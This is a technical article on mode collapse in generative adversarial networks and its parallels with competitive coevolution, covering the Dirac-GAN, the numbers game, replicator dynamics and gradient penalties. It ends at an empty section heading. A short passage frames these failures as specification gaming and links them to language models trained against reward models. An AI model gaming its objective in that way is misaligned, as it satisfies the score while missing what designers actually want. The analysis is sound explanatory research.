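# Mode collapse in generative adversarial networks and its likeness to competitive coevolution

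## What a generative adversarial network is, and what competitive coevolution is

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning system in which two neural networks train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into samples meant to pass as real data, most often images. The discriminator scores samples as real or generated, and the generator learns only from those scores. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), by Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues at the University of Montreal, introduced the method.

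Competitive coevolution is an older technique from evolutionary computation, the branch of computer science that searches for solutions by imitating natural selection. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, and replaces the low scorers with altered copies of the rest. The score, called fitness, usually comes from a fixed formula. In competitive coevolution, a candidate's fitness depends instead on how it does against current opponents, which are also evolving.

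Both methods measure performance against a changing opponent instead of a fixed standard, and practitioners describe their failures in similar words. Researchers have since matched the two sets of failures item by item. Whether the similarity extends beyond wording matters outside image generation too, because developers now train language models against learned reward models, whose scores stand in for what people want.

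### How the two networks train

During training, the program draws a list of random numbers, *z*, and the generator *G* converts it into a sample *G(z)*, for instance the grey level of each pixel in a small picture of a digit. Different lists should give different pictures, so drawing many lists produces samples from a distribution of pictures. The discriminator *D* takes a picture *x*, real or generated, and estimates the probability that *x* came from the training data.

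One formula governs both networks:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G), \qquad V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real } x}\,\log D(x) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{random } z}\,\log\bigl(1 - D(G(z))\bigr)$$

The symbol E stands for an average over whatever its subscript names. The first term averages log *D(x)* over real pictures. It reaches its highest value, zero, when the discriminator gives every real picture a 1, and it falls without limit as those scores approach 0. The second term is the corresponding average over generated pictures, and it is highest when they all score 0. The discriminator is therefore trained to raise *V*, and the generator is trained to lower it. Since the generator appears only in the second term, it can lower *V* only by making pictures that score higher.

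This is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes the solution as a minimisation in an outer loop and a maximisation in an inner one. The inner loop finds the discriminator that does best against each possible generator, and the outer loop picks the generator for which that best result is lowest.

Nobody runs the inner loop to the end. Goodfellow and colleagues judged that too expensive, and on a finite dataset the discriminator would simply overfit. Their procedure alternates:

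1. Draw a batch of random lists and a batch of real pictures. Compute the gradient of *V*, meaning how much *V* would change with a small change in each of the discriminator's weights, and move those weights a little way uphill.
2. Repeat that step *k* times. The original experiments used *k* = 1, the cheapest choice.
3. Draw a fresh batch of random lists, pass them through both networks, and move the generator's weights a little way downhill.

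In the third step, the gradient reaches the generator through the discriminator, and the generator receives no real pictures. The calculation finds which changes to the pixels would raise the score, then which changes to the generator's weights would produce those pixel changes.

Training can stall early on, when the generated pictures are obviously bad and the discriminator scores them near 0, because the second term is nearly flat there. *D* is commonly a logistic function of some inner score, in which case the slope of log(1 − *D*) with respect to that score has size *D*, so a picture rated 0.01 gives a slope of size 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed training the generator to raise log *D(G(z))* instead, which gives a slope of 0.99 for the same picture. This change leaves the game's resting point where it was, but the game is no longer zero-sum.

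As for where the game should lead, the 2014 paper has a proof for ideal conditions. Hold the generator fixed and take any one picture *x*. If it turns up with density *a* in the data and *b* among the generator's outputs, the best possible discriminator maximises *a* log *D* + *b* log(1 − *D*), and the answer is *D* = *a*/(*a* + *b*). Putting that back into the formula gives

$$V = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}, p_g)$$

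where *p*<sub>data</sub> is the distribution of real pictures, *p*<sub>g</sub> is the generator's distribution, and JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are. It is zero only when they are identical. So the generator's best outcome is to match the data exactly, at which point the discriminator gives every picture a score of ½ and *V* stands at −log 4, about −1.39.

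The proof that training converges assumes that the networks can represent any function, that the discriminator reaches its optimum before each generator step, and that each small step changes the generator's distribution directly. In practice, training adjusts the weights of finite networks and updates the discriminator only once or twice before each generator step. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that the guarantee is missing in practice, but noted that such networks perform well.

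### Mode collapse

Mode collapse occurs when a generator covers only some of the modes in the data, or in the extreme case only one. A mode is a distinct cluster of items. If the data are handwritten digits, all ten equally common, each digit is a mode. A generator that produces only convincing 1s, 7s and 9s, whatever random numbers it receives, has collapsed. Each picture looks fine alone, so the missing digits are noticeable only when someone looks at a few dozen pictures together. Some writers use the term "mode dropping" when only some modes are missing.

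The objective does not favour such a generator. Treat each digit as a single item with no variation in handwriting. A 7 makes up a tenth of the data and a third of the generated pictures, so the best discriminator gives it a score of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.33), or about 0.23. A 4 gets a score of 1, since the generator never makes any. *V* is then about −0.70, far above the −1.39 of a generator that makes all ten digits equally often, and the generator's training aims to lower *V*. Mode collapse is therefore a failure to reach the solution of the game, and its cause must lie in the training process or in the limits of the two networks.

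Goodfellow and colleagues warned of one such cause in their 2014 paper. If the generator trains for too long without an update to the discriminator, it may send too many values of *z* to the same *x*, which they called "the Helvetica scenario". This can happen because the second term of the formula doesn't reward variety. While the discriminator is fixed, the generator lowers *V* most by turning every list of random numbers into whichever picture currently scores highest. Only the discriminator's next updates push the generator towards variety, by lowering the score of whatever the generator has begun to overproduce.

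### Sorting networks and their parasites

The experiment that made competitive coevolution popular concerned sorting networks. A sorting network is a list, fixed in advance, of compare-and-swap operations, each of which compares the items in two set positions and swaps them if they are out of order. The goal is to find the shortest list that sorts every possible input. For 16 items, the record in 1962 was 65 operations, which its discoverers conjectured to be the best possible. People then lowered it to 63, to 62, and in 1969 to 60.

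Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, first tried ordinary evolution. He placed 65,536 sorting networks on a grid and scored each by the share of a random sample of inputs that it sorted correctly. The worse half left no offspring, neighbours on the grid mated, and runs lasted up to 5,000 generations. The best network had 65 operations. Hillis found that the population would settle on a decent design that no small change could improve. He also found that the tests became useless after the first few generations, because nearly every viable network passed nearly all of them.

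So he let the tests evolve as well. He called the individuals in this second population "parasites". Each was a set of 10 to 20 test inputs, and it scored a point for every input that the network on the same grid square failed to sort, so one side's success was the other's failure. Runs with parasites produced better networks in less time. The best had 61 operations, one more than the human record.

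The evolving tests helped because they made a flawed design a liability once it was common. Tests that exposed its flaw could then score against many networks, so those tests multiplied and the design became less common. Hillis described successive waves of epidemic and immunity that kept the population in flux for tens of thousands of generations. In this case, an evolving opponent kept the networks from becoming too alike.

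A network that sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s can sort any values, so 65,536 tests are enough to verify a network for 16 items. Cartlidge (2004), in *Rules of Engagement*, a doctoral thesis on coevolution's failures, points out that Hillis could therefore check each generation's best network against the full set of inputs. Most problems have no such complete test, so the only scores available are those from the contest.

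### The numbers game

Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack's 2001 paper, *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, studies what goes wrong in such contests using a very simple model called the "numbers game". Each individual is a number or a short list of numbers, and a rule decides which of two individuals wins. The designer wants bigger numbers, but selection depends only on wins and losses. An observer can see the numbers, and can therefore compare how well the population seems to be doing with how well it is actually doing. The game shows four failures and provides a clear definition of each.

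**Relativism** is the most obvious problem. Scores compare individuals only with their current opponents, so they don't measure absolute quality. In the simplest version of the game, each individual has one number and the higher number wins. An individual at 5 that meets opponents at 3 and 4 gets a perfect score, while one at 95 that meets opponents at 96 and 97 gets zero. *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates* (2014) calls the number itself objective fitness and the count of beaten opponents subjective fitness. Subjective fitness can rise because a population has improved or because its opponents have got worse, and it may not change at all if both populations decline together. Cartlidge therefore considers the usual graph of fitness over time uninformative in coevolution, though it is a reasonable sign of progress in ordinary evolution.

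**Loss of gradient**, also called disengagement, occurs when one side wins so completely that scores no longer separate better opponents from worse. The "gradient" here is any difference in scores that selection can follow, not necessarily the derivative used to train a neural network. Cartlidge deliberately produced disengagement in the one-number game. Two populations, called hosts and parasites, each held 25 strings of 100 bits, and a string's number was its count of 1s. Every string started at zero and played five random opponents per generation. The populations differed only in mutation, where a mutated bit became 1 half the time in hosts and three quarters of the time in parasites.

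In a typical run, the two populations improved together for a while, but between generations 150 and 175, and again from 250 to 500, every parasite beat every host. All hosts then had the same score, as did all parasites, so selection had no effect, and each population drifted back towards the level that mutation alone would produce, about 50 ones for the hosts and 75 for the parasites. When Cartlidge raised the parasites' bias to 0.9, the parasites began winning every contest within 50 generations and continued to do so for the rest of the run.

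His remedy was to stop giving the highest fitness to the parasites that won most often. If *x* is a parasite's score as a fraction of the best parasite's score, he set its fitness to 2*x*/λ − *x*²/λ², which peaks at 1 when *x* = λ. With λ at 0.75, a parasite that wins as often as the best one gets a fitness of 0.89, and one that wins three quarters as often gets 1. When he used this formula from the start, the populations stayed engaged even at a bias of 0.9, and both reached higher numbers. When he introduced it after the populations had separated, it had no effect, because every parasite then had the same score and so got the same fitness.

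Miconi and Channon, in *Strikes-Out Algorithm*, ran into severe loss of gradient in contests between simulated creatures and removed it in a different way. They set two members of one population against the same opponent, counted a defeat against whichever had the worse continuous score, and replaced any individual that reached a fixed number of defeats. This can still rank the two when both lose to the opponent, because one usually loses by less. The method works only where the contest yields more information than a win or a loss.

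**Focusing**, or overspecialisation, occurs when individuals specialise in exploiting their opponents' current weakness and lose, or never gain, other abilities. Cartlidge gives the example of a population of tennis players whose opponents have slow reactions. Hitting harder wins, so the players gain power but lose agility, accuracy and stamina, and they end up playing poorly against an all-round opponent.

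The same thing happens with pairs of numbers if the number on which two individuals differ *most* decides the winner. Against an opponent at (5,5), individuals at (9,5) and (9,2) both win on their first number. Selection will not restore the three points that the individual at (9,2) has lost on its second number, because it wins without them. If an opponent then appears at (5,8), the individual at (9,5) still wins, because the difference of 4 on the first number is larger than the difference of 3 on the second. The individual at (9,2) loses, because it now differs by 6 on the second number.

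**Intransitivity** is the rock-paper-scissors pattern in which A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. Watson and Pollack produced it with a game in which each individual is a pair of numbers. Two individuals are compared only on the number where they differ least, and the one with the larger value there wins. Under this rule, (1,6) beats (4,5), (4,5) beats (2,4), and (2,4) beats (1,6).

| Contest | Difference, first number | Difference, second number | Decided by | Winner |
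|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,6) against (4,5) | 3 | 1 | second: 6 against 5 | (1,6) |
| (4,5) against (2,4) | 2 | 1 | second: 5 against 4 | (4,5) |
| (2,4) against (1,6) | 1 | 2 | first: 2 against 1 | (2,4) |

A population that always adopts whatever beats its present members could go from (2,4) to (4,5), then to (1,6), and back to (2,4). The first step raises both numbers. The second raises one number by 1 and lowers the other by 3, and the third raises one by 1 and lowers the other by 2. Such net losses follow from the rule, because a newcomer that is better on one number and worse on the other wins only if it gains less than it loses.

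Such a cycle makes it possible, but not inevitable, for a population to go round in circles. In *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, Funes and Pujals analysed the simplest algorithm they could think of, which holds one individual, makes a small random change, and keeps the changed version if it beats the original. They proved that it makes steady progress in this same game. It accepts some bad trades, but changes that improve both numbers always win, and on average they outweigh the rest. Progress depends on the average direction of all the winning changes. If these cancel exactly, as they can in a perfectly balanced game, the algorithm wanders at random, and larger populations do not help. If the average points the wrong way, later generations become almost certain to lose to their ancestors. Intransitivity can even be useful. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025)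 notes that it may keep a population diverse by preventing any one strategy from taking over.

Cycling can also happen without intransitivity. Selection doesn't reward a population for beating opponents that have died out, so the population can lose the ability to beat them, and then they can return. One established remedy is a "hall of fame", an archive of past champions that every new individual must also face. Cartlidge describes how current opponents count for less as the archive grows, until the process is close to ordinary evolution against a fixed test, which can get stuck on a design that is only decent.

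Of the four, intransitivity has the most striking examples, and researchers long treated it as the main threat. In *Focusing versus Intransitivity*, Bucci and Pollack (2003) found through experiments on the numbers game that focusing can do more harm than intransitivity, even when the game has no cycles. They also proved that a large class of coevolution problems has the same structure as the numbers game, which makes its lessons harder to dismiss as artefacts of a toy problem.

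### Why these failures count as specification gaming

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies an objective as written but misses what its designer wanted. The tennis players who only hit hard are an example, because the score counted wins against the opponents at hand, and they won. Cartlidge gives a purer example, in which two populations of chess players play each other and take turns as White. If every player deliberately loses every game as Black, each collects half the points without playing good chess, and the arrangement is hard to escape once it has set in. A digit generator that makes only 1s, 7s and 9s is also gaming its specification, as long as the current discriminator gives those pictures high scores. In each case the score rises or holds steady, but it doesn't measure the designer's real aim (good tennis, good chess, all ten digits), because the designer relied on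 the opponent to set the standard. None of this requires intent, only selection or gradient steps that follow the score. Loss of gradient fits the term least well. The winning side has a perfect score and no pressure to improve, but the losing side isn't exploiting anything, because it no longer receives any information about which of its members are better.

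## Mathematical models of oscillation between two gradient learners

Each network in a GAN takes small steps along its own gradient while the other is still changing, so the pair can circle the solution without ever reaching it. Even a GAN with only two parameters can behave this way, and it is simple enough to work through by hand.

### The Dirac-GAN

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) introduces the Dirac-GAN, a GAN with two parameters, θ and ψ. It is named after the Dirac distribution, which puts all its probability on one point. Every real data point is the number 0. The generator ignores its random input and always outputs θ, and the discriminator gives any number *x* the score ψ*x*. The solution is θ = 0 and ψ = 0, where the generator reproduces the data and the discriminator gives every number the same score.

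The easiest loss to follow is the Wasserstein loss, which is the average score of the real data minus the average score of the generated data. Real data score 0 and the generated number scores ψθ, so *V* = −ψθ. The discriminator's training raises *V* and the generator's training lowers it. If both take a step at the same moment with learning rate *h*, the updates are

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + h\psi, \qquad \psi_{\text{new}} = \psi - h\theta$$

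(Mescheder and colleagues give high scores to generated samples instead of real ones. This reverses the direction of travel and changes nothing else.)

The generator moves in whichever direction the score rises, and the discriminator tilts its line to lower the score of the generator's current output. Suppose training starts with the generator at θ = 1 and the discriminator's slope at ψ = 0. The discriminator tilts its line downwards to the right, which moves the generator left, towards the data. The slope keeps getting steeper while θ is positive, so it is steepest when the generator reaches the data, and the generator overshoots. The discriminator then flattens its line and tilts it the other way, which sends the generator back to the right and past the data again.

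With infinitely small steps, the updates become dθ/d*t* = ψ and dψ/d*t* = −θ. The squared distance from the solution, θ² + ψ², changes at the rate 2θψ − 2ψθ, which is zero, so the pair circles the solution at a constant distance.

Larger networks have no such neat solution, so researchers look at the Jacobian at the solution, a matrix that lists how fast each parameter moves in response to a small displacement of each parameter. For the Dirac-GAN it is

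$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda^2 + 1 = 0, \qquad \lambda = \pm i$$

The real part of an eigenvalue λ determines how fast a displacement grows or shrinks, and the imaginary part determines how fast it rotates. Both eigenvalues here are purely imaginary, so the displacement rotates without growing or shrinking.

Real training takes finite steps, and these make matters worse. After one simultaneous step, the squared distance is

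$$(\theta + h\psi)^2 + (\psi - h\theta)^2 = (1 + h^2)(\theta^2 + \psi^2)$$

because the cross terms cancel. Each step therefore multiplies the distance by √(1 + *h*²). With *h* = 0.1 the factor is only about 1.005, but the distance grows about 1.64 times in 100 steps and about 145 times in 1,000. One circuit takes about 63 steps:

| Step | θ (generator's output) | ψ (discriminator's slope) | Situation |
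|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | wrong output, flat discriminator |
| 16 | −0.03 | −1.08 | nearly correct output, steep slope |
| 32 | −1.17 | 0.06 | wrong on the other side, nearly flat |
| 47 | −0.04 | 1.26 | nearly correct again, steep the other way |
| 63 | 1.37 | 0.01 | back where it began, but 37% further out |

A lower learning rate slows the spiral but doesn't stop it. With *h* = 0.01, a circuit takes about 628 steps and ends about 3% further from the centre. Rosca (2023), in *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training*, calls the gap between a finite-step path and its continuous counterpart "discretisation drift" and derives corrected continuous equations that can describe instabilities in two-player games.

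The outward spiral depends on both networks updating at once. If the discriminator updates first and the generator responds to its new slope, as is usual in training, the quantity θ² − *h*θψ + ψ² stays exactly constant. The path is then a slightly squashed circle, and with *h* = 0.1 its distance from the solution varies by about 5% over a circuit. The networks therefore keep circling the solution without moving steadily further from it. Mescheder and colleagues saw the same stable cycles in their simulations.

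The oscillation depends little on the choice of loss. With the original GAN loss, both updates have the same directions as above, multiplied by the probability that the discriminator assigns to the generated number being real. That probability is ½ near the solution, so the rotation is half as fast and the eigenvalues are ±½*i*. A full Wasserstein GAN also limits how steep the discriminator may be, but Mescheder and colleagues proved that it also generally fails to converge if the discriminator takes a fixed number of steps per generator step. The discriminator's best slope jumps from one limit to the other whenever θ changes sign, and its updates are too slow to follow.

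The one exception is the modified loss that Goodfellow and colleagues recommended for practice, in which the generator raises log *D(G(z))*. Mescheder and colleagues found that the continuous version converges with this loss, but extremely slowly. Near the solution, the distance to it shrinks on average at a rate proportional to the cube of that distance. Starting at a distance of 0.1, the pair needs roughly 190 circuits to halve it.

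### Eigenvalues in larger networks

If every eigenvalue has a negative real part, training converges from any start close enough to the solution, provided the learning rate is small enough. If any eigenvalue has a positive real part, it does not. The eigenvalue test is inconclusive when the largest real part is zero, so the Dirac-GAN needs the separate argument about distance.

Even when the eigenvalues have negative real parts, convergence may require an impractically small learning rate. Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, showed that for an eigenvalue −*a* ± *bi* the learning rate must stay below 2*a*/(*a*² + *b*²). With *a* = 0.01, the limit is 200 when there is no rotation (*b* = 0) but about 0.02 when *b* = 1. They also trained a small GAN on eight tight clusters of points arranged in a circle. With ordinary updates, the generator jumped from cluster to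 cluster for 20,000 steps without converging. A modified method that also penalised the size of both networks' gradients converged smoothly. At the point where it converged, most eigenvalues of the ordinary updates lay very close to the imaginary axis.

This result is what the Dirac-GAN would suggest, but Mescheder and colleagues themselves noted in 2018 that the measurement does not settle whether such eigenvalues are common or whether they are the root cause of unstable training. Nagarajan and Kolter had already proved that ordinary GAN training converges locally if the real and generated data are both spread through the whole space of possible samples. Photographs are not spread out this way, because nearly all arrangements of pixels look like noise. Real images therefore lie on or near a thin surface within the space, and the ordinary loss does not discourage the discriminator from having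 a slope that points off that surface. The Dirac-GAN, whose real data is a single point at 0, is the extreme case.

On simple two-dimensional datasets, Mescheder and colleagues found that GANs trained without a penalty reached a different kind of stable solution, in which the discriminator does not become flat around the data. The Dirac-GAN therefore proves that circling is possible and shows how it arises, but it doesn't prove that every unstable GAN is circling.

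### How a gradient penalty damps the rotation

The trouble in the Dirac-GAN is that the discriminator still has a slope when the generator is already right. A gradient penalty charges the discriminator for that slope by adding γψ²/2 to its loss, where γ sets the strength. The generator's update stays the same, and the discriminator's becomes

$$\psi_{\text{new}} = \psi - h(\theta + \gamma\psi)$$

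In continuous time the squared distance now changes at the rate −2γψ², which is never positive. The penalty acts like friction on a swinging pendulum. The eigenvalues become

$$\lambda = -\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - 1}$$

and both have a negative real part for any γ above zero. (For other losses, the square of the rotation speed replaces the 1.)

With γ = 0.2 and *h* = 0.1, the pair still circles, but after 1,000 steps its distance from the solution has fallen below 1% of its initial value, whereas without the penalty it would have grown to 145 times that value. The damping from the penalty has to outweigh the growth caused by simultaneous steps, which in this example requires γ to be larger than *h*. At γ = 2 the rotation disappears. Much stronger penalties slow convergence because they keep the discriminator so flat that it barely guides the generator. At γ = 10, the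 slower of the two eigenvalues is about −0.1, compared with −1 at γ = 2.

The penalty must aim for a slope of zero. An earlier method, WGAN-GP, penalises the discriminator when its slope departs from 1. It doesn't converge on the Dirac-GAN because it keeps pushing the slope towards 1 after the generator has reached the data. Training with the original loss does converge with random noise added to the real and generated samples. Damping the generator's movement also works. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) does this with a penalty that pulls the generator towards a running average of its own past weights, and proves by the same eigenvalue test that the Dirac-GAN then converges locally.

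Mescheder and colleagues extended the result from two numbers to general networks. They studied the penalty applied at real data points (R1) and at generated ones (R2). With either version and a small enough learning rate, training converges if it starts close enough to a solution. The proof assumes that the generator can match the data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any small departure from that match. On two-dimensional data, the penalties gave only slightly better results than ordinary training. They helped much more on images. On all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, training quickly led to mode collapse without a penalty but was stable with R1.

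Newer losses have the same weakness. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) introduced R3GAN, which uses a "relativistic" loss that depends only on the difference between the discriminator's scores for a real sample and a generated one. In the Dirac-GAN the real sample always scores 0, so this loss differs from the original only by a constant. The updates are therefore identical, and the pair still circles without a penalty. Huang and colleagues proved that training with the new loss converges locally when R1 or R2 is added, both in the Dirac-GAN and in general networks.

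### The replicator equation in matching pennies

Evolutionary game theory has an older model that also goes round in circles. The replicator equation describes how the shares of different strategies in a population change under selection. If strategy *i* has share *x*<sub>i</sub> and earns payoff *u*<sub>i</sub>, and the population's average payoff is *ū*, then

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(u_i - \bar{u})$$

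A strategy spreads if it does better than average and declines if it does worse. A strategy with a share of zero stays at zero, since the equation does not include mutation.

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins a point from the other if the sides match, and loses a point if they differ. Now replace the players with two populations. Let *x* be the share of "matchers" that show heads, and *y* the share of "mismatchers" that do. Engel and Piliouras (2023), in *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games*, write out the equations for this case:

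$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 2x(1-x)(2y-1), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = 2y(1-y)(1-2x)$$

When most mismatchers show heads, matchers that show heads do well and multiply. Once most matchers show heads, mismatchers do better with tails, and the cycle repeats. If *x* and *y* are the shares of the two populations showing heads, the only equilibrium with both heads and tails in play is *x* = *y* = ½, and the populations do not approach it. The product *x*(1 − *x*)*y*(1 − *y*) stays constant, which confines them to a closed loop. From *x* = 0.6 and *y* = 0.5, for example, the product is 0.06, and both shares swing between 0.4 and 0.6 indefinitely.

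Larger games behave similarly, though their paths need not close exactly. Boone and Piliouras (2019) proved in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* that in zero-sum evolutionary games nearly every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often, if and only if some equilibrium uses every strategy. If none does, the strategies that appear in no equilibrium die out.

In discrete time, the loops widen. The usual discrete counterpart of the replicator equation is multiplicative weights, which at each step multiplies a strategy's share by *e*<sup>ε*u*</sup>, where *u* is its payoff and ε the step size, then rescales the shares to sum to 1. From *x* = 0.6 and *y* = 0.5, one step with ε = 0.1 leaves *x* unchanged and moves *y* to 0.49. The product falls from 0.06 to 0.05998, so the populations are now on a slightly wider loop. Cheung, in *Multiplicative Weights Updates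 with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, proved that this widening never stops. For any constant step size up to ¼, any start other than an equilibrium, and any threshold above zero, there is a time after which some strategy's share is always below the threshold. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, found that players also move away from equilibrium when they use different or even shrinking step sizes, and when they use gradient descent instead.

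Cheung showed that in two-player zero-sum games with a single equilibrium that uses every strategy, the shares of at least two strategies repeatedly fall arbitrarily close to zero and recover, provided the step is small enough. Real populations are finite, so a strategy that becomes rare enough is lost unless mutation brings it back.

Random noise has a similar effect to finite steps. Engel and Piliouras added random fluctuations to the payoffs in matching pennies and proved that, however small the fluctuations, the populations eventually spend almost all their time near the corners, where nearly everyone on each side shows the same face. GAN training is also noisy, since each step uses a random batch of data, but their theorem concerns the replicator equation and doesn't automatically apply to GANs.

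Discrete-time models also differ from one another. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compared three that all approach the replicator equation as the step size shrinks. In a simple congestion game, where a choice becomes less rewarding as more people make it, the biological model always converged, while multiplicative weights became chaotic at large step sizes. Congestion games are not zero-sum, and near the centre of matching pennies all three models spiral outwards. Still, the result is a reason not to predict a discrete-time model's behaviour from its continuous equation alone.

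### What the two models have in common

Near the equilibrium, the two models are the same equation. Write *x* = ½ + *a* and *y* = ½ + *b*, so that *a* and *b* measure how far each population is from an even split. The replicator equations become

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 4x(1-x)\,b, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = -4y(1-y)\,a$$

When both shares are close to ½, the factors 4*x*(1 − *x*) and 4*y*(1 − *y*) are close to 1, so the equations reduce to approximately d*a*/d*t* = *b* and d*b*/d*t* = −*a*. These are the equations of the Dirac-GAN with the Wasserstein loss, with *a* in place of θ and *b* in place of ψ. The eigenvalues are again ±*i*. A small multiplicative-weights step also multiplies the distance by about √(1 + ε²), the same factor as a simultaneous gradient step.

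This happens because both games are zero-sum. One side's gain is the other's loss, so their effects on each other are equal and opposite, and cancel in the sum that measures distance. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) generalizes the connection to learners that add up each strategy's past payoffs and choose the mix that maximizes their total minus a penalty for extreme mixes. One choice of penalty gives the replicator equation, and another gives a method that follows the payoff gradient while keeping the strategy shares valid. Both kinds of learner, and any pairing of the two, keep returning close to where they started in a zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every strategy.

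Mutation can also damp the oscillation between populations. If a small fraction of each population switches sides at random, both shares are pulled towards ½. This adds terms proportional to −*a* and −*b* to the equations, much as the gradient penalty adds −γψ. Engel and Piliouras note that some methods for making zero-sum learners converge amount to replicator dynamics with mutation or with imperfectly rational players.

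### Where they differ

The likeness weakens with distance from the equilibrium. A share cannot go below 0 or above 1, and the factor 4*x*(1 − *x*) slows a population down as it nears either limit. At *x* = 0.01 the factor is 0.04, so the matchers change at a twenty-fifth of the speed they would have in the Dirac-GAN. Weights in a neural network have no such limits. In the ordinary replicator equation, the closer a loop is to the edge, the longer a circuit takes. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) describes a variant based on log-odds that completes each circuit in matching pennies in a fixed time whatever its starting point, as the Dirac-GAN does with the Wasserstein loss.

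The two games also differ when play is averaged over time. Over many circuits, the players in matching pennies show heads half the time on average, so pooling all their plays gives exactly the equilibrium strategy. Pooling all the outputs of a circling Dirac-GAN generator gives numbers scattered on both sides of 0, even though every real data point is 0. Averaging the generator's weight θ does give 0, but only because this generator's output equals its one weight, which is not true of a deep network.

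The replicator equation also assumes a fixed set of strategies with fixed payoffs, whereas in a GAN the generator can produce new samples and the discriminator keeps changing their payoffs. Skoulakis, Fiez and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared*, removed part of this difference by letting the payoffs evolve along with the populations, and they proved that a broad class of such systems still repeatedly returns close to its starting point. They mention evolutionary methods for training GANs as an example of such coevolution, but their theorem applies when both populations and payoffs follow replicator dynamics, not when networks follow gradients.

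Neither model explains mode collapse. The Dirac-GAN has only one data point, so it has only one mode to cover. In matching pennies, a strategy can nearly vanish, which resembles a lost mode more than the overshooting of the Dirac-GAN's generator does.

The convergence proofs apply only to training that starts near a solution, and they don't establish how near it must be. A new generator, however, starts with random weights and produces noise. Huang and colleagues tested training from such a start, using images that combine handwritten digits into 1,000 equally common modes. With R1 alone, training diverged early under both the original loss and the relativistic one, and varying the penalty's strength from 0.1 to 100 did not stabilize the relativistic version. Adding R2 made training stable under both losses, although the generator trained with the original loss still missed some modes.

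This failure does not appear in the Dirac-GAN. Its discriminator is a straight line, so penalizing the slope at the real data also penalizes it at the generated data, and in continuous time the penalized generator and discriminator converge from any starting point. A deep discriminator, by contrast, can be flat around the real images and very steep around the generated ones. In the runs that diverged, the discriminator's gradient exploded on generated samples, where R1 does not act.

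*Controlled-Minimax* (2026) notes that existing guarantees often depend on treating the updates as linear near a solution, and uses methods from control theory to damp oscillation, including in a large image generator. Another approach is to study GANs simple enough to solve exactly over a whole training run. *Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments* (2026) describes an earlier single-layer model of this kind, in which the learning rates and the amount of noise determine whether the GAN recovers the data, oscillates, fails to learn or undergoes mode collapse.

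## Mathematical models of mode collapse

The Dirac-GAN has only one mode, but a model of mode collapse needs at least two. Theorists have built several such models, and each explains the missing modes by a different cause: the order in which the networks respond to each other, a discriminator that stops working, the weights shared by all of a generator's outputs, a discriminator too small to detect missing modes, or the shape of the loss.

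### The order of play

In the GAN formula, with its outer minimisation and inner maximisation, the generator in effect commits first and the discriminator replies. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* considers what happens if the order is reversed:

$$\max_D \min_G V(D,G)$$

Now the discriminator moves first, and the generator's best reply is the Helvetica scenario, in which it maps every list of random numbers to the point the discriminator scores highest. Actual training follows neither order, because both networks take small steps and the procedure favours neither. The tutorial suggests that people train GANs hoping for the result of the generator moving first, but often get something like the Helvetica scenario.

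A very small preference in the discriminator is enough to cause mode collapse. Suppose the discriminator scores 7s at 0.6 and every other digit at 0.5. A generator that makes all ten digits equally often gets an average log(1 − *D*) of about −0.72, while one that makes only 7s gets −0.92, which is better because the generator is minimizing this value. Once the discriminator learns to score 7s lower, another digit becomes the generator's best choice. The tutorial reproduces a run by Metz and colleagues in which a generator trained on a ring of clusters produced one cluster at a time and moved to another whenever the discriminator learned to reject it.

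Reversing the order removes the penalty for collapse but does not reward it. If the discriminator has to commit first, its safest choice is to score every digit ½. *V* is then −1.39 for every generator, whether it makes only 7s or all ten digits. If the scores are at all uneven, however, the generator does best by making only the highest-scoring digits.

This explanation assumes that the generator can move all its outputs to one place before the discriminator reacts. It therefore predicts complete collapse, which the tutorial describes as rare in practice. Partial collapse is common, for instance when many pictures share the same colours or show the same dog from different angles.

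The tutorial also argues that the Jensen–Shannon divergence's tolerance of missing modes does not explain mode collapse. GANs still collapse when trained on an approximation to a divergence that punishes missing modes heavily, and generators often end up with fewer modes than the Jensen–Shannon divergence would favour.

If the order of play is the problem, it should help to include the discriminator's response in the generator's gradient. Metz and colleagues did this with "unrolling", which computes the discriminator's next few updates and differentiates through them. Fully maximising over the discriminator takes tens of thousands of steps, but they found that unrolling ten or fewer noticeably reduced the number of missing modes.

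This explanation is the closest to focusing in coevolution. The tennis players who only hit hard were also giving the best reply to their current opponents.

### Discriminator collapse

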